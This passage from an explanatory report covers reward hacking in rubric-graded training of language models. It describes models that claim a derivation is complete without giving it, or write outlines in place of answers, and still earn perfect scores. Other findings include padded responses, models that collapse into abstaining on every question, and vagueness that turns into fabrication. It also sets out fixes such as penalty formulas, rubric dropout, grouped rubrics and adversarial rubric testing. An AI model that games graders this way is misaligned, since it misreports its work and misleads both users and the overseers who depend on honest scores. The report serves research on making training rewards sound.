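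To find out what the judges got wrong, Mahmoud and colleagues had language models describe and sort all 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs. The airliner examples below are invented, and the last two shares are calculated from the paper's totals.

| The judge's mistake | Share | What it might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts one part of a requirement that has several | 32.9% | The criterion asks for drag and fuel, and the response mentions only fuel |
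| Accepts a response on the right topic without the specific claim | 21.1% | "Aerodynamic factors" passes as the rise in drag |
| Infers a claim that the response doesn't make | 17.9% | "Costly" passes as an explanation of fuel use |
| Accepts a claim without the reason, contrast or qualifier required | 16.6% | "Airliners stay below the speed of sound", with no reason |
| Accepts a related but different idea | 8.3% | The noise of sonic booms passes as drag |
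| Accepts fewer items than required | 3.1% | One cause passes where the criterion asks for three |

Two of these mistakes, accepting mere relevance and overlooking a missing reason, would reward plausible non-answers almost by definition. A judge that makes the first will credit a response that is on topic but lacks the cause, and a judge that makes the second will credit a bare statement of fact. Together they make up 37.7% of the wrong credits. In one of the paper's examples of a missing reason, the judge checked that a response gave a recommendation but not that it explained why the recommendation was necessary.

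The 37.7% figure is a share of the judges' mistakes on individual criteria, not the share of responses that were non-answers. A response that fails one criterion may give the main cause elsewhere, and the category for missing reasons also includes missing contrasts and qualifiers. The mix of mistakes hardly changed during training, so the model wasn't specialising in leaving out reasons. With the weak judge, it gained more undeserved credit of every kind, about seven times as much as with the strong one.

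Running a panel of three leading models at every check is expensive, but Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper warning sign that needs no outside judge. They gave the model the rubric, had it write responses, and then measured how much less probable those responses were under the same model without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric. With the weak judge, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, then stopped shrinking or widened. The weak judge's scores kept rising almost to the end, so they did not show when to stop.

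### Announcing an answer instead of giving one

The most extreme case comes from another team's paper, *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, October 2026), which compared two ways of preparing small models for training on rubrics. With one of them, the model learned to produce statements that it had answered.

For example, one task was to derive a formula in statistical physics. The model wrote that "the final Boltzmann distribution is derived", that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the rubric criteria. The quoted part of the response contained no derivation, yet the judge gave it a perfect score. A response from the other model did write out formulas and scored 0.648.

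After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of the first model's responses for mentioning the rubric or including assurances about their own correctness, structure or length. The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged responses, with instructions not to give credit for such claims alone and to quote the text that met each criterion about content. The average score for all responses, flagged or not, fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Since the unflagged responses kept their original scores, the flagged ones must have lost about 0.57 on average.

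| Grading of the same 4,096 responses | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.830 |
| New instructions, with quotations | 0.422 |
| After removing credit for missing or empty quotations | 0.404 |

Nearly all of the fall came from the judge's new verdicts, and checking the quotations afterwards added little. But the judge received the warning and the demand for quotations together, so the experiment can't show how much each helped.

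The 0.404 also comes from only one late point in one training run. In the paper's main comparison, GPT-4o-mini graded responses to new questions under similarly strict instructions, and models prepared in the same way scored 0.68 and 0.82. These scores can't be compared directly with the 0.404 because both the judge and the responses were different. Mahmoud and colleagues had found that GPT-4o-mini judged science answers leniently, which may explain part of the difference.

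Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest that this behaviour began in the fine-tuning before the reinforcement stage. A larger model wrote the example answers. It could see the rubric and was told to maximise the score without mentioning the rubric. Its answers may have included claims to be complete alongside real content, and the small model learned to imitate both. In the reinforcement stage, the judge gave credit for the claims, and making a claim is presumably much easier for a small model than deriving a formula.

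The other model wrote its own responses instead of copying complete answers, and at each token the training moved its probabilities towards those of the larger model, which could again see the rubric. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the phrase search flagged only 1.7% of its responses, and regrading lowered its score only from 0.894 to 0.889. The same kind of reward therefore had very different effects depending on what the model had learned to write beforehand, which fits the condition that a habit must be present before training can amplify it.

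The first model also had little to push it back towards real answers. Reinforcement learning of this kind compares several responses to the same question and favours those that score above the group's average. By step 600, all eight responses had a perfect rubric score in 41.2% of groups, so the rubric could no longer distinguish a response that gave a derivation from one that only announced it.

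In another run, the researchers asked the larger model for complete answers without telling it to maximise the score. The small model then found a different shortcut and began to write instructions for an answer. One question was why solid-state drives (SSDs) don't need defragmentation, which gathers the scattered pieces of a file. They don't need it because they have no mechanical arm to move between the pieces, as a hard disk does, and the extra writing wears them out. The model responded with instructions to discuss "the performance implications of defragmentation on SSDs" and the advantages of spreading writes evenly across the drive.

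The judge gave this response 30 points out of 30. It is only one example, but it is the most direct example of a missing cause in any of these studies, because it responds to a why-question, stays on topic without explaining anything, and was rewarded in training. By step 896, 42.6% of all responses contained at least five bullet points beginning with words such as "Discuss" or "Provide", and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. Those figures cover every kind of question, and some of the flagged responses may have been legitimate advice.

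Most people would notice at once that such a response is an outline, but a typical plausible non-answer is harder to spot. These experiments show how empty a model's answers can become when the judge doesn't check for content. A model trained on human ratings would have to produce subtler non-answers to be rated highly.

### Larger models and stronger judges

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) saw the same decline in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had a stronger model grade the responses to questions from other datasets. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score for the largest model peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then fell while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 20 points from its peak. If the stronger judge were only stricter,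 its scores would have been lower throughout, but they would not have fallen as the training judge's rose.

Late in training, the responses were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. On science questions, every response ran to the length limit. These responses are empty in a sense, but Yang and colleagues didn't count how many lacked a cause.

All these studies used small models, and today's leading assistants may behave differently. Within the range tested, size offered little protection. In the medical runs with the weak judge, Mahmoud and colleagues also trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel rated the larger models' answers higher, but the exploitation rate rose by about 25 percentage points at all three sizes. Yang and colleagues found that the training judge gave larger models less undeserved credit, but larger models' scores from the stronger judge did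 not consistently fall less after the peak than those of smaller models.

The quality of the judge mattered much more, but the stronger judge in Yang and colleagues' experiments cost at least 20 times as much as the one they used for training. The training judge had to grade 16 responses to every question at every step.

Even a strong judge doesn't guarantee better answers. Mahmoud and colleagues used one to train a model on medical questions. When the panel graded with the rubric, it preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric it preferred the original model's on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. Its responses were nearly three times as long as the original model's.

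The share of criteria for stating specific facts that the model met rose from 21% to 34%, so these responses weren't getting vaguer. Those criteria made up almost half the weight in the rubrics. After training, someone who asked that model a medical "why" question would probably have been more likely to get the cause, but would have had to find it in a much longer response with more false claims.

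## How to penalize non-answers without rewarding invention

A developer who lowers the score for vague replies also changes how every alternative compares, including an invented cause. It is therefore best to choose all the scores together. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for the correct cause, 0 for abstaining, −c for a wrong cause and v for a vague reply. A model that would be right with probability p scores p − (1 − p)c on average by naming a cause. If v is at least 0, naming one is the best choice when

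p > (v + c) / (1 + c)

With c = 1 and v = 0.3, the threshold is 0.65. A model that is 60% sure about the drag would score higher by saying that flying faster is costly and complex than by naming the drag. If v is 0 or less, a vague reply no longer beats abstaining, so the threshold falls to c / (1 + c), or 0.5, and the same model scores highest by naming the drag. At v = 0, a vague reply still ties with "I don't know", so v should be slightly negative.

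A large penalty for vagueness is risky when a model rarely abstains. If the model is choosing between a vague reply and a guess, the formula above applies even when v is negative. With c = 1 and v = −0.2, guessing has the higher expected score when confidence is above 40%. With v = −1, a vague reply scores the same as a false one, so guessing has the higher expected score at any confidence above zero.

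Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make a similar calculation without the vague reply. They argue that models go on hallucinating partly because most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". On such a test guessing can't lose points, so a model should always guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile only above t. A threshold of 0.9 needs a penalty of 9, and one of 0.75 needs a penalty of 3. (The paper gives 2 for 0.75, but a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.)

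This argument explains invention better than it explains vagueness. A strict test that asks for a date gives no credit for "Sometime in autumn", so a model does better to guess "September 30", which might be right. Non-answers raise the score only when a lenient grader gives them some credit, and that credit can also discourage guessing. Suppose v, the credit for a vague answer, is 0.3 and wrong causes lose no points. The model then names a cause only when it is at least 30% sure. If the developer removes the credit for vagueness, the threshold drops to 0 and the model guesses instead, so the developer has to penalize wrong causes first.

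### When the grader misses invented causes

So far the grader has caught every wrong cause. If it catches only a share d of them and gives the rest full credit, a cause that the model simply made up scores on average

(1 − d) − dc

With c = 1 and a catch rate of 40%, the expected score for inventing a cause is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. This is higher than the score for abstaining, even if the model has no information about the real cause.

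| Share of wrong causes caught | Average score for an invented cause (c = 1) | Confidence at which naming a cause beats abstaining | Penalty needed to restore a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −1.0 | 50% | 1 |
| 80% | −0.6 | 38% | 1.5 |
| 60% | −0.2 | 17% | 2.3 |
| 40% | +0.2 | Any | 4 |

Raising the penalty for answers graded wrong can also discourage correct answers, because graders reject some correct causes. If a grader wrongly rejects one correct cause in five, a penalty of 4 gives a correct answer an average score of 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so even a model with 100% confidence in the correct cause gains nothing by giving it.

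A safer rule is to give 1 point only for a cause that matches the reference answer, deduct c points for one the grader can show is false, and give 0 for anything it can't settle. If the grader catches 40% of invented causes, they then average −0.4c points each. But a correct cause missing from the reference also scores 0, so someone should regularly review the unsettled causes and add the correct ones to the reference.

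Because training favours whatever the grader misses, a catch rate from before training is likely to be too optimistic afterwards.

### How the same rule can silence a model

Training experiments on short factual questions support the basic idea. *TruthRL* (2025) reports that rewarding only correct answers quickly drove abstention to almost nothing, while scoring correct answers 1, abstentions 0 and wrong answers −1 preserved it. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward based on checking responses against retrieved documents. After training with this reward, an 8-billion-parameter model abstained on 55.2% of the questions in one test and 27.5% in another, mostly where it would otherwise have been wrong. Its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms.

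But a model can also learn to abstain on everything. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain how in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. Let a be the probability that the model answers instead of abstaining. The training signal for that choice contains the factor a(1 − a), which shrinks towards zero as answers become rare. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model should pull it back, but it contains the same factor and fades too. The risk arises when the training questions are hard enough that answering all of them would lose points. The pressure to abstain on hard questions then extends to easy ones, and the model gets stuck abstaining.

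They tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using a mix of questions it usually got right and questions it usually got wrong. On 500 new questions of the easier kind, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right 94 to 97% of the time. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. A model with 7 billion parameters collapsed just as quickly and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps. The average reward rises towards 0 during such a collapse, so the collapse looks like progress on a training chart.

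Comparing each response with its group's average can also cancel the effect of a large penalty, because a common version of the method divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. If only one response in a group of G answers and the rest abstain, that answer's adjusted score is √(G − 1) when it is right and −√(G − 1) when it is wrong, whatever the penalty c. A penalty of 4, chosen to make up for a weak grader, would then have the same effect as a penalty of 1.

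Che and colleagues recommend making the model answer every question during training and report its confidence r separately. The reward is

α × Y + 1 − (Y − r)²

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The developer applies the threshold only when people use the model, by showing "I don't know" in place of low-confidence answers. The weight α has to be above 1. Without the first term, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports this accurately would average 0.79, but it could score 1 by always being wrong and reporting zero confidence. With α = 2, the honest 30% earns 1.39 and deliberate failure still earns 1.

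In their one run of this method at 7 billion parameters, the model ended up answering 98% of the questions, with 94% accuracy. But a program could grade the answers to these questions, and the model had no option to answer vaguely. For why-questions, the grader would have to count a non-answer as wrong. Otherwise, the model could satisfy the requirement to answer by writing one.

Other researchers keep abstention as a choice and adjust its score. *KARL* (2026) also found that fixed scores of 1, 0 and −1 could push a model into an "abstention trap" early in training. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) sets a separate reward for abstaining on each question, based on the model's estimated ability, and lowers that reward when the model starts to refuse too often. A developer who sees abstention climbing on easy questions can try this before redesigning the whole reward.

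### Retraining the reward model

If the score comes from a reward model, the developer can't set v directly and has to teach it to the model. Bharadwaj and colleagues, who measured how often reward models prefer vague answers, also tried to correct the preference through counterfactual data augmentation, which adds artificial comparisons to the training data. They took real comparisons in which neither response was vague, had GPT-4o rewrite the losing response to be vaguer, and trained the reward models to score the original winner above the rewrite. They used 1,000 of these pairs.

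Afterwards, the reward models disagreed with the human majority about vague answers 22.8 percentage points less often (give or take about 13 points), and they chose the vague version about 30 points less often. The same treatment worked less well on features that the models hadn't already overvalued. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, though both increases could be due to chance. Retraining against vagueness, length and jargon together still reduced the preference for vague versions from about 61% to 38.5%, and lowered scores on a general test of reward models by only about 0.9%.

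The study stopped at the reward model and didn't train an assistant on the corrected scores. For why-questions the pairs also leave a gap, because none of them was designed to make a specific falsehood lose to a vague truth. A reward model could learn from them that specific claims are always better. A developer could close the gap by adding several kinds of pair:

| Better response | Worse response | What the pair discourages |
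|---|---|---|
| True cause | Non-answer | Leaving the cause out |
| True cause | "I don't know why." | Abstaining without need |
| "I don't know why." | Non-answer | Hiding ignorance |
| Non-answer | Invented cause | Making up detail |

The last row guards against the worst side effect of penalizing non-answers, which is rewarding invention. In the airliner case, the non-answer "costly and complex" should score higher than the invented 1974 treaty, even though the project is meant to reduce non-answers.

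### Penalizing evasion directly

A more direct approach is to detect evasive replies and deduct points. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Self-Play*, did this in a setting where one model, the generator, learned to write false answers and another learned to detect them. The generator read a question with supporting documents and earned more points the more often its false answer fooled the detector. To stop it from earning points for true answers, the researchers required each response either to leave out the correct answer or to mention a name that wasn't in the documents or the question.

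The generator then began to score by refusing or writing trivial replies, which left out the correct answer without making a false claim for the detector to find. The researchers responded by giving such replies −1. They used a keyword search to find refusals and a language model to look for evasive answers. The model's instructions give a good test for telling evasion from error, using a question about the year a certain English chemist died. Replying that he was William Crookes, a prominent chemist of the mid-19th century, is evasive, while replying that he died in 1905 is wrong but not evasive.

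The researchers then removed each safeguard in turn:

| Version | Truly false answers in a hand-checked sample | Average reward | Responses with a positive reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safeguards | 90% | 0.288 | 91 of 500 |
| No penalty for trivial replies | 70% | 0.333 | 277 of 500 |
| No check that the answer was false | 0% | 1.000 | 500 of 500 |

The improvement from 70% to 90% is weak evidence because the researchers checked only ten responses for each version, so the difference is just two responses. The count of rewarded responses changed much more, but it doesn't show how many of those responses were evasive.

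The generator in *Hallucination Self-Play* was meant to produce falsehoods, so it lost a point for evading and gained points for falsehoods that went undetected. The same incentives could teach an assistant to invent answers if its developer penalizes vagueness and the grader misses inventions. The developer would also have to exempt refusals from the penalty, or the model would have no honest alternative when it doesn't know the answer.

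Checking only for truth has the opposite problem, because it can reward true statements that don't answer the question. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes a model rewarded only for factual precision, the share of its claims that are true. Precision rose by 24.7 percentage points, but the new answers beat the original model's in only 43.5% of comparisons, partly because some of the facts were less relevant. Also rewarding the number of facts cut the win rate to 36.9%, and the answers filled up with true but general statements that were less relevant to the question. Adding a reward for relevance raised the win rate to 54.4%, with precision still 23.1 points above the original model's. A grader for why-questions likewise needs to check both that the answer gives a cause and that the cause is true.

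### Changing how a rubric works

Yang and colleagues' rubric-trained models ended up writing mostly headings and placeholders. The researchers tried to prevent this with Rubric Dropout, which removes a random share of the criteria at every training step. Responses to the same question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies only one criterion then raises the score only some of the time.

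Dropping 30 to 50% of the criteria worked best. For an 8-billion-parameter model, dropping half raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical ones. The best scores during training hardly changed, so the method mostly slowed the later decline. On science questions, it helped most with criteria that asked for analysis, such as comparisons (from 41.9% to 55.9%). Dropping 60% did slightly worse than dropping none. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses also did slightly worse, perhaps because it increased the pressure on the criteria the model was already exploiting. Each result comes from a single training run.

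Dropping rubric criteria at random, without exceptions, could backfire on why-questions. If the criterion that requires a cause is dropped, the remaining criteria may cover only the topic, and a non-answer gets full marks at that step. The developer should therefore always keep that criterion and drop only the others. If several criteria require the same thing in different words, it is better to drop them together. At a dropout rate of 50%, the program drops both of two near-copies in a quarter of the steps if it treats them separately, and in half if it treats them as a block.

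*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to the way most rubrics add up points, which means a response can make up for missing a key criterion by meeting several easy ones. To see what a medical rubric rewarded, the researchers edited an untrained model's answers and regraded them. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9.

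Their alternative, called protocol-level rubrics, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only when the response meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels the credit for a specific fault, such as delaying urgent care. In the rubric from the start of this report, mentioning cost was worth 3 points and explaining the rise in drag was worth 5. If the two were grouped, a response would earn 8 points for doing both and otherwise nothing. If the model explained the drag in 20% of its responses, always mentioning cost would add an average of 1.6 points instead of 3, and it would add nothing to a response that didn't explain the drag.

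The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions and graded it on two measures. Coverage is its score on the same kind of detailed rubric that the training used. Appropriateness is its score on separate criteria that physicians wrote, such as whether the answer clearly tells someone to seek emergency care.

| How the training reward combined the criteria | Appropriateness | Coverage |
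|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Changing only how the criteria combine recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Neither changing their weights nor making the answers 42% shorter helped. Even the best version stayed far below the untrained model. Credit still adds up across groups, so the model could gain by adding material, and its answers were more than three times as long as before. In science, regrouping the criteria without rewriting them recovered little. For a why-question, these results suggest putting the cause in a group that no other points can replace.

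### A rubric for the airliner question

The sample rubric below does not add points. The judge goes through the checks in order, stops at the first one that applies, and quotes the words that meet it.

| Check | Score | Response that would get this score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Gives a false cause, even alongside a true one | −1 | "A 1974 treaty caps airliners at 500 knots." |
| 2. Says that drag climbs steeply near the speed of sound, and gives this as the reason | 1 | "Jets already cruise just below the speed where shock waves make drag shoot up." |
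| 3. Gives a specific part of the explanation, such as much higher fuel use or engines that work best at lower speeds | 0.2 | "A faster airliner would burn a lot more fuel on every flight." |
| 4. Openly says that it doesn't know | 0 | "I'm not sure why speeds levelled off." |
| 5. Stays on topic but does none of these | −0.2 | "Aerodynamic and economic factors make faster flight unattractive." |

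Words such as "aerodynamic", "cost" and "Concorde" get no points by themselves. The standard non-answer got 5 out of 10 under the additive rubric, but under this one it scores below an honest "I don't know". Check 2 also gives full marks to answers in plain wording.

Check 1 comes first so that a model can't earn credit by listing five causes, one of which might be right. The score in check 3 is low because a true but partial explanation is a safe choice, much like a vague reply when v is positive. With a score of 0.2, a model does better by giving the full cause when its confidence in that cause is above 60%. With a score of 0.5, the threshold would rise to 75%, and "it would burn more fuel" could become the new stock reply.

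Before training on a rubric, a developer should try to cheat it. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) automates this with language models. One model writes a bad response that meets every criterion, another confirms that the defect is serious, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds. On pairs of responses with a known winner, the revised rubrics picked the winner 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in a single pass. When the model only described possible weaknesses, without writing a bad response, accuracy was 71.7%. The rubrics hardly grew longer, so the gain came from better criteria.

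Someone might attack the airliner rubric with the response, "Drag climbs steeply near the speed of sound, but airliners fly too slowly for that to matter." If check 2 required only a statement about drag, this response would get full marks while denying the explanation, so the check also requires the response to give drag as the reason.

### Checks after training

A judge model from another developer is the cheapest second check on whether the fix worked, and it should grade some responses without seeing the rubric. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges without a rubric compared models before and after training on the weighted sum. On medical questions, both preferred the earlier model, in 66% and 94% of pairs. On science questions, one preferred it in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%. When judges disagree that much, only subject experts can settle the question. They should apply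 the four-label coding sheet to a random mixture of old and new responses, without knowing which is which.

True but irrelevant statements can inflate factual precision, so the most useful figure is the share of named causes that are true. Checking dates, numbers and names separately is also useful, because a model pushed to be specific is likely to invent them.

An answer's length and the position of the cause can both reveal padding. In one medical example from the same study, the advice to call an ambulance first appeared after more than 2,000 characters. Many readers will miss a cause stated that late, even though the model included it.

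Abstention should be measured separately on two kinds of questions. It should stay low when the model can pick the cause from a list of options, and be high when nobody can answer the question yet or it concerns events after the training data ends. Kalai and colleagues also suggest stating different confidence thresholds in the prompt and checking whether the model responds to them. A model that abstains no more often at 90% than at 50% hasn't learned from the scores to weigh its own uncertainty.

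These invented results show how two outcomes that look alike at first would differ:

| Measure | Before | Real improvement | Vagueness turned into fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cause | 55% | 66% | 57% |
| Partial answer | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Abstention | 5% | 14% | 2% |
| False cause | 10% | 8% | 29% |
| Non-answer | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| Share of named causes that are true | 85% | 89% | 66% |
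| Average score, every false cause caught | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Average score, 40% of false causes caught | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

Non-answers fall from 20% to 2% in both cases, and with the weak grader even the fabricating model's score improves, from 0.55 to 0.64. The warning signs are that false causes rise by about as much as non-answers fall, true causes barely increase, and the model abstains less often. A developer who sees this pattern should go back to the earlier model and improve the grader's catch rate before penalizing vagueness again.
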